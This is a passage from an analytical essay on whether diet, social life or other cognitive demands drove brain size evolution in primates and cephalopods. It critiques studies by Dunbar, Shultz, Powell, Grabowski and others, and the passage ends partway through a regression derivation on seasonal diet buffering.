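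Dunbar and Shultz (2023), in *Four errors and a fallacy*, distinguish three roles diet could have. Diet is a selection pressure if larger-brained animals find more food and so leave more young. It is a constraint if something else favours a larger brain but only animals on a rich diet can fuel one. It is a by-product if the brain grew for some other reason and later allowed cleverer foraging.

They write the constraint version as a formula:

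(A ⇒ B) ⇒ (B ⇔ C)

Here A is group size, B is brain size and C is diet. In words, the need for larger groups selects for a larger brain, and the brain can grow only if the diet improves with it. In the by-product version, (A ⇒ B) ⇒ C, larger groups lead to a larger brain first, and the diet changes afterwards.

The double arrow is a stronger claim than Dunbar and Shultz's argument requires. They suggest that some species fuelled a larger brain without changing diet, by growing a larger body, which uses less energy per kilogram. They also allow that diet may sometimes be a selection pressure as well as a constraint.

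Their objection is a fair warning about how to interpret the regressions, but it is not a reason to avoid running them. In the D, k and M model, a brain below its energy ceiling has size b = D/k, and taking logarithms gives

log(b) = log(D) − log(k)

This equation includes both cognitive demand and energetic constraint. If group size measures demand and fruit in the diet indicates a weaker constraint, it is appropriate to regress brain size on both, and both should have an effect. A strong effect of diet would not show that no other demand was needed.

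For a species at its ceiling M, extra demand has no effect on brain size. Group size should therefore predict brain size better among species with energy to spare than among those at their ceiling. Powell and colleagues' regressions can't detect this pattern because they estimate a single effect of group size for all diets.

DeCasien's position is closer to Dunbar's than their dispute suggests. She told Smithsonian Magazine that a better diet makes a larger brain possible but doesn't explain why a larger brain would be an advantage. She attributes the advantage to the difficulty of finding good fruit. Dunbar objected that this amounts to saying that better diets drove the evolution of large brains to allow better diets. But this isn't circular if it happens in small steps. A monkey with a slightly better memory finds more fruit and raises more young, and the same advantage can recur in later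 generations.

Diet may also affect the social demand. *Colobus* monkeys need so much time to ferment leaves that they have too little left for the grooming needed to hold a large group together. Dunbar and Shultz cite modelling in which a switch to more fruit would free enough time for *Colobus* to live in groups as large as those of the closely related red colobus. Fruit would then supply energy and also raise D by making larger groups possible.

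### Reversing the regression

Dunbar and Shultz reanalysed the data from DeCasien and colleagues' 2017 study of primate diets. Body mass, fruit and group size all significantly predicted brain size. The standardised effects of fruit and group size were similar, at 0.096 and 0.113. DeCasien and colleagues had found no significant effect of group size (p = 0.74), a result that Dunbar and Shultz could not reproduce. When they made group size the outcome instead, brain size was the only significant predictor, and fruit had no detectable effect (p = 0.992).

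They consider the second regression, with group size as the outcome, the proper test. They argue that an animal's brain limits the size of group it can live in today, but that its present group can't have determined its species' brain size. In their view, studies with brain size as the outcome found no effect of group size because those studies tested the wrong hypothesis.

However, reversing an ordinary regression can't produce that disagreement, because the test of the link between two variables gives the same p-value whichever is the outcome, as long as the other variables stay the same. Dunbar and Shultz, for example, report p = 0.001 for the link between brain size and group size in both directions. Correcting for shared ancestry can make the two p-values differ, but they report finding the effect with and without the correction. The conflict with the original p-value of 0.74 remains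 unexplained.

The second regression doesn't show that larger groups came before larger brains, either. Dunbar and Shultz found that brain size predicts group size, and that fruit adds nothing to the prediction once the regression includes brain size. The same pattern would appear if the difficulty of finding fruit had selected for larger brains, which later allowed primates to manage larger groups.

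### What path analysis can establish

Dunbar and Shultz recommend path analysis, the method Song and colleagues used, for handling several causes at once. Path analysis of one of Powell and colleagues' datasets produced a diagram with arrows from brain size to group size and to diet. Dunbar and Shultz interpret these arrows as present-day limits left by past selection, so they reverse both to recover the history. They then treat group size as a selection pressure on the brain and diet as a constraint. But the two arrows are of the same kind, so the different labels come from the theory rather than the data.

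Powell and colleagues object that path analysis only arranges regression coefficients to suit a causal hypothesis and can't discover causes from correlations. A simple example supports most of this objection. Suppose relative brain size correlates at 0.6 with group size and at 0.5 with the share of fruit in the diet. If group size and fruit share are related only through the brain, their correlation should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

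| Causal arrangement | Possible history | Expected correlation between group size and fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Group size → brain → fruit | Groups selected for larger brains, which needed or allowed a fruit diet | 0.3 |
| Fruit → brain → group size | Fruit enlarged brains, which allowed larger groups | 0.3 |
| Group size ← brain → fruit | Brains grew for another reason and allowed both | 0.3 |
| Group size → brain ← fruit | Groups and fruit enlarged brains independently | 0 |

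Powell and colleagues slightly overstate their case, because path analysis could distinguish the last arrangement from the others. It could not distinguish among the first three, which predict identical correlations. An arrow from fruit to the brain also doesn't show whether fruit supplied energy or was difficult to find.

Researchers can reconstruct ancestral species to work out whether social life or brain size changed first. Dunbar and Shultz report that in carnivores and ungulates, social life usually changed before brain size. In primates, which are central to their argument, the two appear to have changed together too quickly for the method to separate them, so the order of events doesn't establish that living in groups drove brain growth.

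Shultz and Dunbar's path models of brain regions, first published in 2022, are more informative. Group size was associated with the neocortex, while fruit was associated with the rest of the brain and negatively associated with the neocortex. This counts against some versions of the foraging view, because one might expect fruit-eaters to have a larger neocortex if eating fruit had selected for better planning and decision-making. It counts less against versions based on spatial memory, because the hippocampus, which supports spatial memory, is outside the neocortex.

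The result is also hard to reconcile with Dunbar and Shultz's view. Neocortical tissue needs energy too, and it makes up at least half of the brain in primates. If fruit supplies the energy for a neocortex that social life has enlarged, species with a larger neocortex should tend to eat more fruit, not less. Dunbar and Shultz suggest a trade-off between neocortex size and body size in dangerous habitats, but this further hypothesis needs its own test.

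### Why home range may predict brain size better than diet

Powell and colleagues' study is the main evidence against the social part of the argument. They combined the same brain measurements with two compilations of primate behaviour, one by Isler and the other by Nunn and van Schaik. Each regression included body mass and five other predictors, which were home range size, leaf-eating, group size, whether a species is active by day and whether it lives on the ground. The table gives *t*-values for three of them. A *t*-value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are significant at the 5% level.

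| Predictor | Isler, 144 species | Nunn and van Schaik, 104 species | Isler, matched 99 species | Nunn and van Schaik, matched 99 species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home range size | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Leaf-eating | −1.7 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.1 |
| Group size | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Home range size was significant in three of the four analyses, leaf-eating in one and group size in none. The last two columns cover the same species but differ in whether diet or home range is significant. Body mass alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in Isler's full dataset and 73% in the other dataset. Adding all five behavioural predictors raised these figures only to 80% and 75%. With so little variation left to explain, modest errors in the behavioural data can change which predictor appears strongest.

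Such errors are likely. In one population of yellow baboons, group size ranged from 8 to 44, and estimates of home range vary about 100-fold across baboon populations. Dunbar and Shultz reply that published averages of group size agree fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.76 between the five largest compilations. They attribute more of the error to definitions. Most databases list orangutans as solitary, for example, although they appear to live in loose communities of about 14.

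Powell and colleagues also use the home range result against the energetic part of the argument. They reason that if social life selects for larger brains and a richer diet only fuels them, diet should be more strongly correlated with brain size than home range is. They found that home range had the stronger correlation.

That prediction doesn't follow, because the two variables differ in how well they measure an animal's energy supply. The study classified diet only as leaf-eating or not, but it measured home range on a continuous scale, and home range also reflects diet because fruit-eaters need larger ranges. For example, energy intake might be the only influence on relative brain size and have a correlation of 0.5 with it. If leaf-eating had a correlation of 0.5 with energy intake and home range one of 0.7, their correlations with brain size would be 0.25 and 0.35. Home range would then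 be the better predictor even though remembering a large area had no effect on the brain. The ranking doesn't favour an energetic explanation either, because a large range may also require a better memory.

The results for group size are a more serious problem for Dunbar and Shultz, whose formula starts with an effect of group size on brain size. Group size appeared in the best models for both datasets only when Powell and colleagues restricted them to the species in a 1981 collection of brain measurements by Heinz Stephan and colleagues. Dunbar had used this collection for the original social brain research. Powell and colleagues used whole-brain size throughout, so the choice of species must explain at least part of the difference, though defenders of the hypothesis might attribute the better results to the collection's neocortex volumes.

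### Dunbar's comparison of species pairs

Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, reused the Stephan collection to test whether brain size increases after body size as species evolve. A 1999 study by Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn had compared pairs of living species and found no such delay. Dunbar used the same pairs, such as howler and woolly monkeys, with newer estimates of when each pair diverged. He kept the old collection partly to make the results comparable and partly because its brain and body weights come from the same animals. In larger datasets, the two weights often come from different populations, and body mass can differ by up to 50% between populations of one species.

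The method compares the difference in brain size within each pair of species with the difference expected from body size. If one species weighs twice as much as the other, its brain should be about 1.5 times as large, given the slope of 0.59 used earlier. If its brain is 1.7 times as large, the brain is about 13% larger than expected. Dunbar then asked whether pairs with a positive deviation like this also differed in how much fruit they ate.

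Across 24 pairs, the deviation in brain size tended to increase with the difference in fruit, with a correlation of 0.415 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.022. This correlation accounts for about 17% of the variation. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.70, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

A second test compared the difference in fruit between pairs with positive and negative brain deviations. It found no significant difference across all 24 pairs (one-tailed p = 0.151), but the result was significant in the 18 pairs left when Dunbar excluded the strepsirrhines (one-tailed p = 0.029). His reason for excluding them is that most of those in the sample eat insects and have smaller brains. Insects are a rich food, so the percentage of fruit is a poor guide to their energy supply. But the effect is significant only in a subset of a small sample, so it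 needs to be confirmed in new data.

One-tailed tests count only evidence in the predicted direction. They are defensible here because earlier studies had linked fruit to larger brains, but they make the evidence look stronger than two-tailed tests would. The two-tailed p-values would be about 0.044 for the correlation and 0.058 for the comparison without strepsirrhines, and the second is above the usual 5% threshold.

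Dunbar concludes that significant growth in brain size was possible only when species adopted a diet with more fruit. A correlation of 0.415 can't show that more fruit was necessary, and the muriqui, which has a large brain and a leafy diet, is an exception. The correlation also isn't evidence for a social demand over a foraging one, because the foraging view also predicts that species that eat more fruit will have larger brains. The result marks a change in Dunbar's position. In 2017 he told Smithsonian Magazine that research since 1992 had disproved the claim that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters.

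### Clusters and mediation

In Dunbar's analysis of the delay between body and brain growth, time since divergence explained 20% of the variation in brain deviations across all the pairs. This rose to 89% after a clustering algorithm sorted the pairs into five groups.

Much of this improvement comes from the method. The algorithm grouped pairs by their distance from a sloping line, which divided the graph into sloping bands. Points inside a narrow band will lie close to a sloping line even if the bands have no biological meaning. One of the five clusters also contained only one pair, humans and chimpanzees. The correlation between fruit and brain size doesn't depend on the clusters.

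Dunbar also ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third. He tried all six possible orders of group size, brain size and body size. Only the path from group size through brain size to body size was significant (p = 0.028, versus at least 0.103 for the others). He infers that larger groups selected for larger brains, which selected for larger bodies because larger bodies use energy more efficiently.

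This analysis did not include diet, so it does not test whether fruit supplied the energy for brains that had grown larger because of group living. A p-value of 0.028 is also weak support when it is the best of six, since a standard correction for six tests would require a value below about 0.008. As in the fruit example, the reverse path, from body size through brain size to group size, predicts the same correlations, so a higher p-value for that path is not evidence that causation ran the other way.

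The proposed energy saving from a larger body is also uncertain. If metabolic rate rises with body mass to the power 0.75, doubling an animal's mass reduces its energy use per kilogram by 16% but raises its total energy use by 68%. In Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's calculation, heavier primates have less feeding time to spare for their brains. Dunbar's evidence for a delay also implies that bodies grew before brains. Since selection can't favor a trait for a future benefit, larger bodies must have had some other advantage at the time.

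### A demand that need not be social

Dunbar and Shultz are right that an energetic constraint alone can't explain large brains, since the D, k and M model also needs some cognitive demand. But the model works the same way whether that demand comes from companions, food or predators, so a correlation between fruit-eating and brain size can't show which of these is the source.

Group living remains a reasonable candidate for the cognitive demand. Grabowski and colleagues found that both diet and sociality affected primate brain size. Chambers and colleagues linked whole-brain size to two measures of sociality, although diet appeared in all of their best models. In Dunbar's species pairs, brain size correlated more strongly with group size (0.612) than with fruit in the diet, but the pairs came from the collection in which Powell and colleagues also found an effect of group size that did not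 appear in larger samples.

Dunbar and Shultz propose that self-control links brain size to group size, because an animal in a group has to stop feeding when its companions want to rest or move on. Using scores from two self-control tasks, they found a significant indirect path from brain size through self-control to group size (p = 0.034). The corresponding path to the percentage of fruit in the diet was not significant (p = 0.648). But that percentage does not measure how much self-control a species needs to find its food, so the comparison is not a fair test of foraging.

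Other evidence counts against group living as the source of the demand. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) describes an earlier study by the same researchers in which daily travel distance had about ten times as much weight as group size. That study covered only five primate species, and long journeys require energy as well as navigation. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reports that environment explains brain size better than social life does in octopuses, squid and their relatives.

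Predation could create a cognitive demand independent of social life. Dunbar and Shultz cite studies in which larger-brained mammals suffered less predation than smaller-brained mammals in the same habitat, regardless of group size. A larger brain might help an animal notice a leopard and escape. Predation, which Dunbar and Shultz say selected for larger groups, could then have selected for larger brains directly, with fruit supplying the energy in either case.

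## Whether fruit-eating enlarged brains or leaf-eating reduced them

Most of the accounts so far assume that a lineage took up fruit and its brain then grew. The gap between living species would look the same if leaf-eating had reduced brains instead. Suppose a fruit-eating monkey has a 100 g brain and a leaf-eating relative of the same body weight has an 80 g brain. If their common ancestor's brain was 80 g, the fruit-eater's grew; if it was 100 g, the leaf-eater's shrank; and if it was 60 g, both grew, but by different amounts. In all three cases, the living fruit-eater's brain is 25% larger than the leaf-eater's.

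Aiello and Milton both used the link between diet and brain size to explain why brains grew in human ancestors and in fruit-eating monkeys. If the link exists mainly because leaf-eaters evolved smaller brains, it is weaker evidence about what caused brains to grow.

### Small-brained ancestors

Over primate history, brains have grown more often than they have shrunk. Venditti and colleagues describe a sustained increase in primates' relative brain mass that lasted more than 55 million years. In *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010) used data from 37 living and 23 extinct species to estimate ancestral brain sizes. Absolute and relative brain mass generally rose, but both fell along several branches.

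Early monkeys seem to have had small brains. *Chilecebus*, a South American monkey that lived 20 million years ago, scores 0.79 on a measure of relative brain size that corrects for kinship, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *20-million-year-old Skull Suggests Complex Brain Evolution in Monkeys, Apes*. Most living monkeys score between 0.86 and 3.39. In *Cerebral complexity preceded enlarged brain size and reduced olfactory bulbs*, Gonzales (2015) concluded from a cast of the braincase of *Victoriapithecus*, a fossil Old World monkey, that Old World monkeys' brains became complex before they became large. Some leaf-eating monkeys may therefore have larger brains than their distant ancestors, though fruit-eaters' brains have grown more.

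### A model of brains evolving towards an optimum

Grabowski and colleagues tried to recover more of this history. They classified 128 primate species by diet, mating system and group size, and used the family tree to estimate when each lineage changed its diet or mating system. They then fitted a model in which each combination of diet and mating system has its own best brain size, and a lineage's brain evolves towards the best size for its current way of life:

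dy = −α(y − θ)dt + b·dx + σ·dB

Here y is the logarithm of brain volume, θ is the optimum and x is the logarithm of body mass. The first term pulls the brain towards the optimum, more strongly the further away it is. The second adds the change in brain size that immediately accompanies a change in body size, and the third adds random change. The rate α is easier to interpret as a half-life, ln(2)/α, which is the time a lineage takes on average to cover half the distance to its optimum.

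In one version of the model for lemurs and their relatives, the optimal relative brain size for leaf-eaters was 28% below that for other species, with a half-life of 4.4 million years. On these figures, a lemur lineage that switches to leaves would have a brain about 15% smaller after 4.4 million years and 22% smaller after 8.8 million. However, the effect of diet disappears in a model where relative brain size drifts at random along the tree. *Diet drove brain and dental morphological coevolution in strepsirrhine primates* also reports markedly smaller relative brain sizes in leaf-eaters, but the differences between diets were not quite significant (p = 0.07).

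Across all primates, the estimated half-life was about 192 million years, or 263% of the tree's age of 73 million years, but the data are compatible with anything from about 31 million years to infinity. With a half-life of 192 million years, a lineage would cover only 23% of the distance to its optimum in the whole history of primates. The estimated optima are also far outside the range of real brain sizes. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compare how far apart two lineages would be if they had followed different ways of life for all 73 million years.

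There are two such comparisons for diet. Where several males and several females mate with one another, leaf-eating lowers the logarithm of brain volume by an estimated 0.67 (standard error 0.54), a reduction in volume of almost 50%. Where each male's range overlaps those of several solitary females, it lowers the logarithm by an estimated 0.44 (standard error 0.53), a reduction of 36%. The approximate 95% interval runs from a brain 82% smaller to one 47% larger in the first comparison, and from 77% smaller to 82% larger in the second, so leaf-eating may have no effect in either case.

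No primate has eaten leaves for 73 million years, so these percentages are rates of change rather than differences measurable in a living species. At the faster rate, a leaf-eating lineage would take about 23 million years to fall as far behind a fruit-eating one as leaf-eaters were in the 2017 study.

The case for an effect of diet is stronger when judged by how well the whole model fits. The best model included diet, mating system and group size, and easily outperformed a model with body mass alone, even after a penalty for its extra variables. Together, the three predictors explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body mass left unexplained, or 35% according to the table of results. Since body mass alone explained 80% of the total variation, the three predictors added only about 7%, and diet accounts for just part of that.

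### Why Grabowski and colleagues favour a reduction

Grabowski and colleagues conclude that their results fit a decrease in brain size in leaf-eaters better than an increase in fruit-eaters. Fruit was probably the ancestral diet of monkeys and apes, so leaf-eating was the later change. The best model also separated species with bodily adaptations for digesting leaves from all the rest, grouping insect-eaters and gum-eaters with fruit-eaters. If eating fruit had caused the difference, separating fruit-eaters from all other species should have worked better.

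But the model cannot show that any brain became smaller. All 128 species are alive today, so it estimates only differences between trends, and those differences would be the same if brains in every lineage had also shared an upward trend. Leaf-eaters' brains may have shrunk, or they may have grown more slowly than those of fruit-eaters. Early monkeys had small brains, which makes slower growth a serious possibility.

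The effect of leaf-eating also varies with mating system in the monkeys of Central and South America. Their brains seem to adapt quickly, with a half-life of about 1.3 million years, and diet and mating system explain 93% of the variation in brain size that remains after accounting for body mass. Where several males and females mate with one another, the estimated optimal brain size is 17% higher for leaf-eaters than for other species, a difference well within the margin of error. Where one male lives with several females, it is 75% lower for leaf-eaters, but the other species with this mating system have brains much smaller than their supposed optimum. The analysis divides 32 species among six combinations of diet and mating system, so a few species can strongly influence the estimates.

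### Two explanations of a reduction

Even if leaf-eating did reduce brain size, the reason could be energetic constraint or cognitive demand. Grabowski and colleagues offer an interpretation of each kind. In the energetic interpretation, leaf-eaters evolved a large stomach and digestive system, which took energy away from the brain. In the cognitive interpretation, fruit-eating ancestors had large brains because finding fruit was difficult, and selection kept their brains large as long as the lineage ate fruit. When a lineage switched to leaves, selection for large brains relaxed and the energy went to digestion instead.

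In the D, k and M model, the first interpretation is that brains shrank because the energy brain tissue requires (k) rose or the energy ceiling (M) fell. The second is that they shrank because cognitive demand (D) fell. The opposite changes would explain brains that grew.

| | Energetic constraint | Cognitive demand |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit-eating enlarged brains | Richer food lowered k or raised M | Food that was harder to find raised D |
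| Leaf-eating reduced brains | Poorer food and a larger gut raised k or lowered M | Food that was easier to find lowered D |

Even if we knew whether fruit-eating enlarged brains or leaf-eating reduced them, we would not know whether energetic constraint or cognitive demand was the reason. Energy also matters if leaf-eaters' brains shrank because their diet demanded less cognition, since a brain that has become less useful shrinks only if a smaller one is an advantage. If brain tissue used no energy and had no other drawback, a leaf-eater could keep its ancestors' large brain indefinitely.

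If the half-life really is tens of millions of years, a hard ceiling is an unlikely cause of the reduction, because a lineage whose new diet can't fuel its existing brain has to lose brain tissue quickly, find the energy elsewhere or die out. A slow decline fits a modest rise in k or a modest fall in D better. However, Grabowski and colleagues note that a model may exaggerate such delays if it leaves out other influences on the brain. Their half-lives for lemurs and for New World monkeys are also much shorter.

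### Which changed first, the gut or the brain

The order of events could help separate the two interpretations. If digestion took energy from the brain, the gut should have grown before or while the brain shrank. If the brain shrank first, a larger gut can't be the original cause. That would favour relaxed cognitive demand, although poorer food could still have reduced the brain before the gut adapted.

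Researchers would also need to know when body size changed, since evolving a larger body lowers relative brain size even if the brain doesn't shrink. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* found signs that brain size lags behind body size as carnivores evolve larger bodies. Species whose bodies had recently become larger had smaller brains than their weight predicted. Grabowski and colleagues assume in their model that the brain responds to body size at once, so they could mistake this delay for an effect of diet if leaf-eaters tend to evolve larger bodies.

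Howler monkeys are the best-studied case. Hartwig, Rosenberger and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Brain Size, Gut Size, and Evolution in New World Monkeys*, argue that the howler lineage already had a small brain before its teeth were fully adapted to leaves. Their evidence is two extinct monkeys with small brains. *Paralouatta*, from Cuba, had teeth much less specialised for leaves than a howler's, and a very large Brazilian species now called *Cartelles* apparently ate fruit. On this reading, neither digesting leaves nor the ease of finding them explains why the brain became small. Hartwig and colleagues suggest that the howling apparatus may have been responsible. The face shifted forwards and upwards to make room for it in the throat, which may have left less space for the brain.

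More recent fossil evidence has weakened that argument. *Mandibular Specimens of Stirtonia victoriae from the La Victoria Formation* (Cooke, Knigge and colleagues, 2026) describes lower jaws from an early member of the howler lineage that lived in Colombia about 13.5 million years ago. The shape of its molars indicates a diet with many leaves, the earliest known case of committed leaf-eating among New World monkeys. The two small-brained fossils are more than 10 million years younger, so their small brains may have evolved long after the lineage began eating leaves. Cooke and colleagues also note that the front teeth of *Cartelles* suggest it may have eaten many leaves, and that *Paralouatta* may not belong to the howler lineage at all. A braincase as old as the Colombian jaws would help show whether leaf-eating or small brains came first.

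It isn't certain that howlers' brains shrank. Hartwig and colleagues consider a reduction likely but find its starting point hard to establish. In three of the four main groups of New World monkeys, the smaller-brained genera tend to belong to the older branches, and relative brain size seems to have increased independently in at least three lineages, including the one that contains spider monkeys. Much of the difference between Milton's howlers and spider monkeys could therefore come from brain growth in the spider monkeys' lineage. A rich diet alone would not explain that growth well if, as Allen and Kay concluded, the diet was probably in place before the growth began.

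### Similar guts, different brains

Comparisons of living species are more useful when the species digest food similarly but otherwise live differently. Hartwig and colleagues provide data on one such pair, the white-faced saki and the black bearded saki, two related South American monkeys that eat many seeds. Seeds, like leaves, can contain toxins that slow digestion. The two species have almost identical gut sizes for their body weight, and similar proportions of stomach and large intestine to small intestine. Yet the white-faced saki's brain is about 1.8 times as large as that of a typical mammal of its weight, while the bearded saki's is about 2.3 times.

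A large gut evidently doesn't prevent a relatively large brain from evolving. Bearded sakis and their close relatives search for food over ranges of 130 to 550 hectares and live in groups that can exceed 30 animals, while white-faced sakis usually live in pairs. Hartwig and colleagues suspect that group size matters most. The comparison therefore supports cognitive demand over digestion as the explanation for the difference in brain size, but it can't separate the effects of social life from those of finding food. It also covers only one pair of species, with gut measurements from few animals. The bearded saki may simply take in more energy.

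The muriqui, the large-brained leaf-eater that appeared to contradict Aiello, is now a weaker exception. According to Cooke and colleagues, a study in an unfragmented forest found that muriquis ate much more fruit than earlier reports suggested. Those reports may partly reflect a shortage of fruit in damaged forests. If the diet recorded for a species today differs from the one it evolved on, it is harder to tell whether its brain grew or shrank, and why.

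### How the choice of data changes the answer

Grabowski and colleagues' model depends on the same kinds of compiled data as earlier regressions, and those data are themselves a problem. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) tested how easily the results change. Using data on 40 primate species, they ran phylogenetic regressions with every combination of six common predictors: the number of females in a group, the number of males, age at female maturity, lifespan, rate of innovation and percentage of fruit in the diet. Every model also included body mass. They ran 63 models of whole-brain size and 63 of neocortex size, with each predictor appearing in 32 models of each set.

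Fruit was a significant predictor of whole-brain size in 26 of the 32 models, and the number of females in 4. For neocortex size, the number of females was significant in all 32 models and fruit in none. Shultz and Dunbar's path models of brain regions show a similar pattern. A researcher could therefore make the results favour diet or social life by choosing which brain measure to report.

The results also depended on the data source. Wartel and colleagues reanalysed DeCasien and colleagues' 2017 study, in which diet but not group size predicted brain size. When they kept the original brain measurements but pooled the data on diet and group size with other sources, neither predictor was significant. When they kept the original data on diet and group size but used measurements of actual brains instead of skull capacities, group size became significant and diet did not. Powell and colleagues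 had found that results shifted in a similar way when they changed only the behavioural data.

Wartel and colleagues write that "we could have presented support for any hypothesis of our choice". That claim overstates how unstable the effect of fruit was within their own dataset, where the p-value for its effect on whole-brain size never rose above 0.061. A p-value can move from 0.04 to 0.06 with almost no change in the estimated effect. The reversals between data sources are more worrying, because nobody has shown which source is best. Body mass explained 94% of the variation in brain size in their data, which left even less for other predictors to explain than in Powell and colleagues' datasets.

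Grabowski and colleagues reduce some of these problems by using a larger sample and allowing for measurement error. But estimating whether brains grew or shrank is harder than estimating the present difference between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters, because it also requires inferring the diets and mating systems of ancestors that nobody has observed. Their finding that brain size evolved differently in leaf-eaters than in other primates seems more secure than any particular percentage.

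### Cephalopods as a test without much social life

In primates, diet is hard to separate from social life. This is less of a problem in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, which have large brains for invertebrates but mostly live alone. Most die after breeding once and give their young little or no care, so prolonged feeding by parents can't explain their large brains either.

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* tests a mathematical model's prediction in these animals. The model assumes that larger brains need more energy but can store more useful knowledge, such as where to find food or how to avoid predators. For animals that learn by themselves rather than from one another, it predicts larger brains where knowledge brings in more calories, and little or no benefit from living in groups.

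The researchers collected data on 79 species, about 10% of those alive today. They measured brain size as the volume of the central nervous system and body size as the length of the mantle, the main part of the body. Their regressions controlled for shared ancestry and for how much scientists had studied each species. The main predictors were whether a species lives on or near the seafloor or in open water, how deep it lives, and whether it is solitary or lives in schools. The table gives effects in standard deviations of log brain volume. For depth, it shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in log depth.

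| Predictor | Effect on brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seafloor rather than open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Schooling rather than solitary | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

Species on the seafloor and in shallower water had larger brains for their body size. Schooling species tended to have smaller brains than solitary ones, though the interval also includes no effect and a small positive effect. The estimate was almost the same among the 54 squid and cuttlefish species alone (−0.24), so it was not due only to octopuses, which are solitary and have large brains.

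The result shows that large brains can evolve without a complex social life, but it is a weak test of Dunbar and Shultz's theory. That theory concerns animals that keep track of particular companions over long periods, which a squid in a school may not do. Social life could still have driven brain growth in monkeys even if it had no effect in cephalopods.

The study also does not separate the effects of food supply and cognitive demand. The researchers describe shallow seafloors as both richer in calories and more complex than deep or open water. An octopus on a reef has more to eat than a squid in the deep sea, but it also deals with more kinds of prey and hiding places. Its larger brain could reflect the extra energy, the harder problems or both. The researchers collected data on the variety of each species' prey and predators, which might have helped measure complexity, but too many values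 were missing for firm conclusions.

Here too, it is unclear whether life on the seafloor enlarged brains or life in open water reduced them. The researchers add that larger brains may have allowed some species to move into richer and more complex habitats, or that habitat may be linked to another trait that evolved with the brain. A more informative comparison would include open water with plentiful food and complex seafloors with little food, so that energy and habitat complexity no longer rise together.

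## Whether lean seasons favour larger or smaller brains

Fruit is richer in energy and harder to find than leaves, so energetic constraint and cognitive demand both predict larger brains in fruit-eaters. They make opposite predictions about lean seasons, because food then becomes both scarcer and harder to find. Regular shortages should keep brains small if energy limits brain size, but should favour large brains if these help animals find food in bad months.

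The energetic prediction depends on the worst part of the year rather than the average. A brain needs fuel every day, so in the D, k and M model an animal's leanest months largely determine its ceiling M. Most animals have to fuel much the same brain all year, but the common shrew partly avoids this problem because its brain shrinks from summer to winter. *Captivity alters behaviour but not seasonal brain size change*, published in 2025, found no significant difference in winter brain size between wild shrews and shrews kept for six months in semi-natural enclosures, though the estimate was imprecise.

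The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts the opposite. It holds that larger brains evolved because they help animals change their behaviour when conditions change, for example by switching to foods that are harder to reach. WashU's *Insect diet helped early humans build bigger brains, study suggests* (2014) describes Amanda Melin's five-year study of capuchins in Costa Rica, which links dexterity and tool use to foraging for buried or embedded insects. Melin suggests that digging for insects when food was scarce may also have contributed to human cognitive evolution.

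### Seasons in the habitat and seasons in the diet

Janneke van Woerden, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler tested both predictions in strepsirrhines in 2010, in catarrhines (the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia) in 2012, and in New World monkeys in 2014. Willems joined them for the 2012 study. Their method separates the seasonality of a species' habitat from the seasonality of its diet. In *Social and Ecological Aspects of Brain Size Evolution*, Graber (2017) explains the calculation in a chapter written with van Woerden, van Schaik and Isler.

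Both measures are coefficients of variation, meaning the standard deviation over the year divided by the mean. For the habitat, the researchers use monthly satellite readings of how green the vegetation is. For the diet, they rank a species' foods by nutritional value, take the best food that makes up at least 10% of the yearly diet, and calculate how much its share varies from month to month. Buffering is the difference between the two:

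buffering = habitat seasonality − diet seasonality

The figures below are invented. Species A and B share a forest with a marked lean season, while species C lives in a forest with a steadier food supply.

| | Each of six good months | Each of six lean months | Yearly mean | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenness of the seasonal forest | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Fruit in species A's diet | 60% | 30% | 45% | 0.33 |
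| Fruit in species B's diet | 50% | 40% | 45% | 0.11 |
| Greenness of the steady forest | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.11 |
| Fruit in species C's diet | 50% | 40% | 45% | 0.11 |

Species A has a buffering score of 0.33 − 0.33 = 0, because its diet varies as much as its habitat. Species B scores 0.33 − 0.11 = 0.22, and species C scores 0. All three eat the same proportion of fruit over the year, so they would look identical in a study of average diet. If only steady energy matters, B and C should have equally large brains and A a smaller one. If animals use their brains to buffer their diets, B should have a larger brain than C, because it needs more skill to keep its diet equally steady.

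The diet measure records what an animal eats but not how much. A species that eats the same foods all year but half as much in winter would appear to have a constant diet. Graber left out strict meat-eaters and strict plant-eaters for this reason.

### Results in primates and other mammals

According to Graber, van Woerden and colleagues found that lemur and anthropoid species with more seasonal diets had smaller brains relative to body size. Larger-brained anthropoids also buffered more against seasonal changes in food. In the 2012 study, for example, large-brained species such as great apes had steadier diets than expected from their habitats. The evidence for buffering in lemurs was weaker.

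Graber then applied the method to 41 other mammals: 29 carnivorans (the group that includes bears, badgers and dogs), 11 rodents and the wild boar. Species with more seasonal diets again had smaller brains (p = 0.031). Adding 74 primates from the earlier work gave a similar effect with stronger statistical support (p = 0.001). In both samples, brains were about 6% smaller for each doubling of diet seasonality. The link between brain size and buffering was not statistically significant in either the non-primates (p = 0.090) or the combined sample (p = 0.060).

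Graber takes the first result as support for the expensive brain hypothesis, but the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts it too. If larger brains help animals keep their diets steady, larger-brained species will have steadier diets whether or not energy ever limited their brain size.

The buffering test is better at separating the two. Because diet seasonality is part of the buffering score, Graber includes it in the regression as a control. Writing H for habitat seasonality and S for diet seasonality, the regression is roughly

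H − S = a + b·S + c·(brain size)

Moving S to the right-hand side gives

H = a + (b + 1)·S + c·(brain size)

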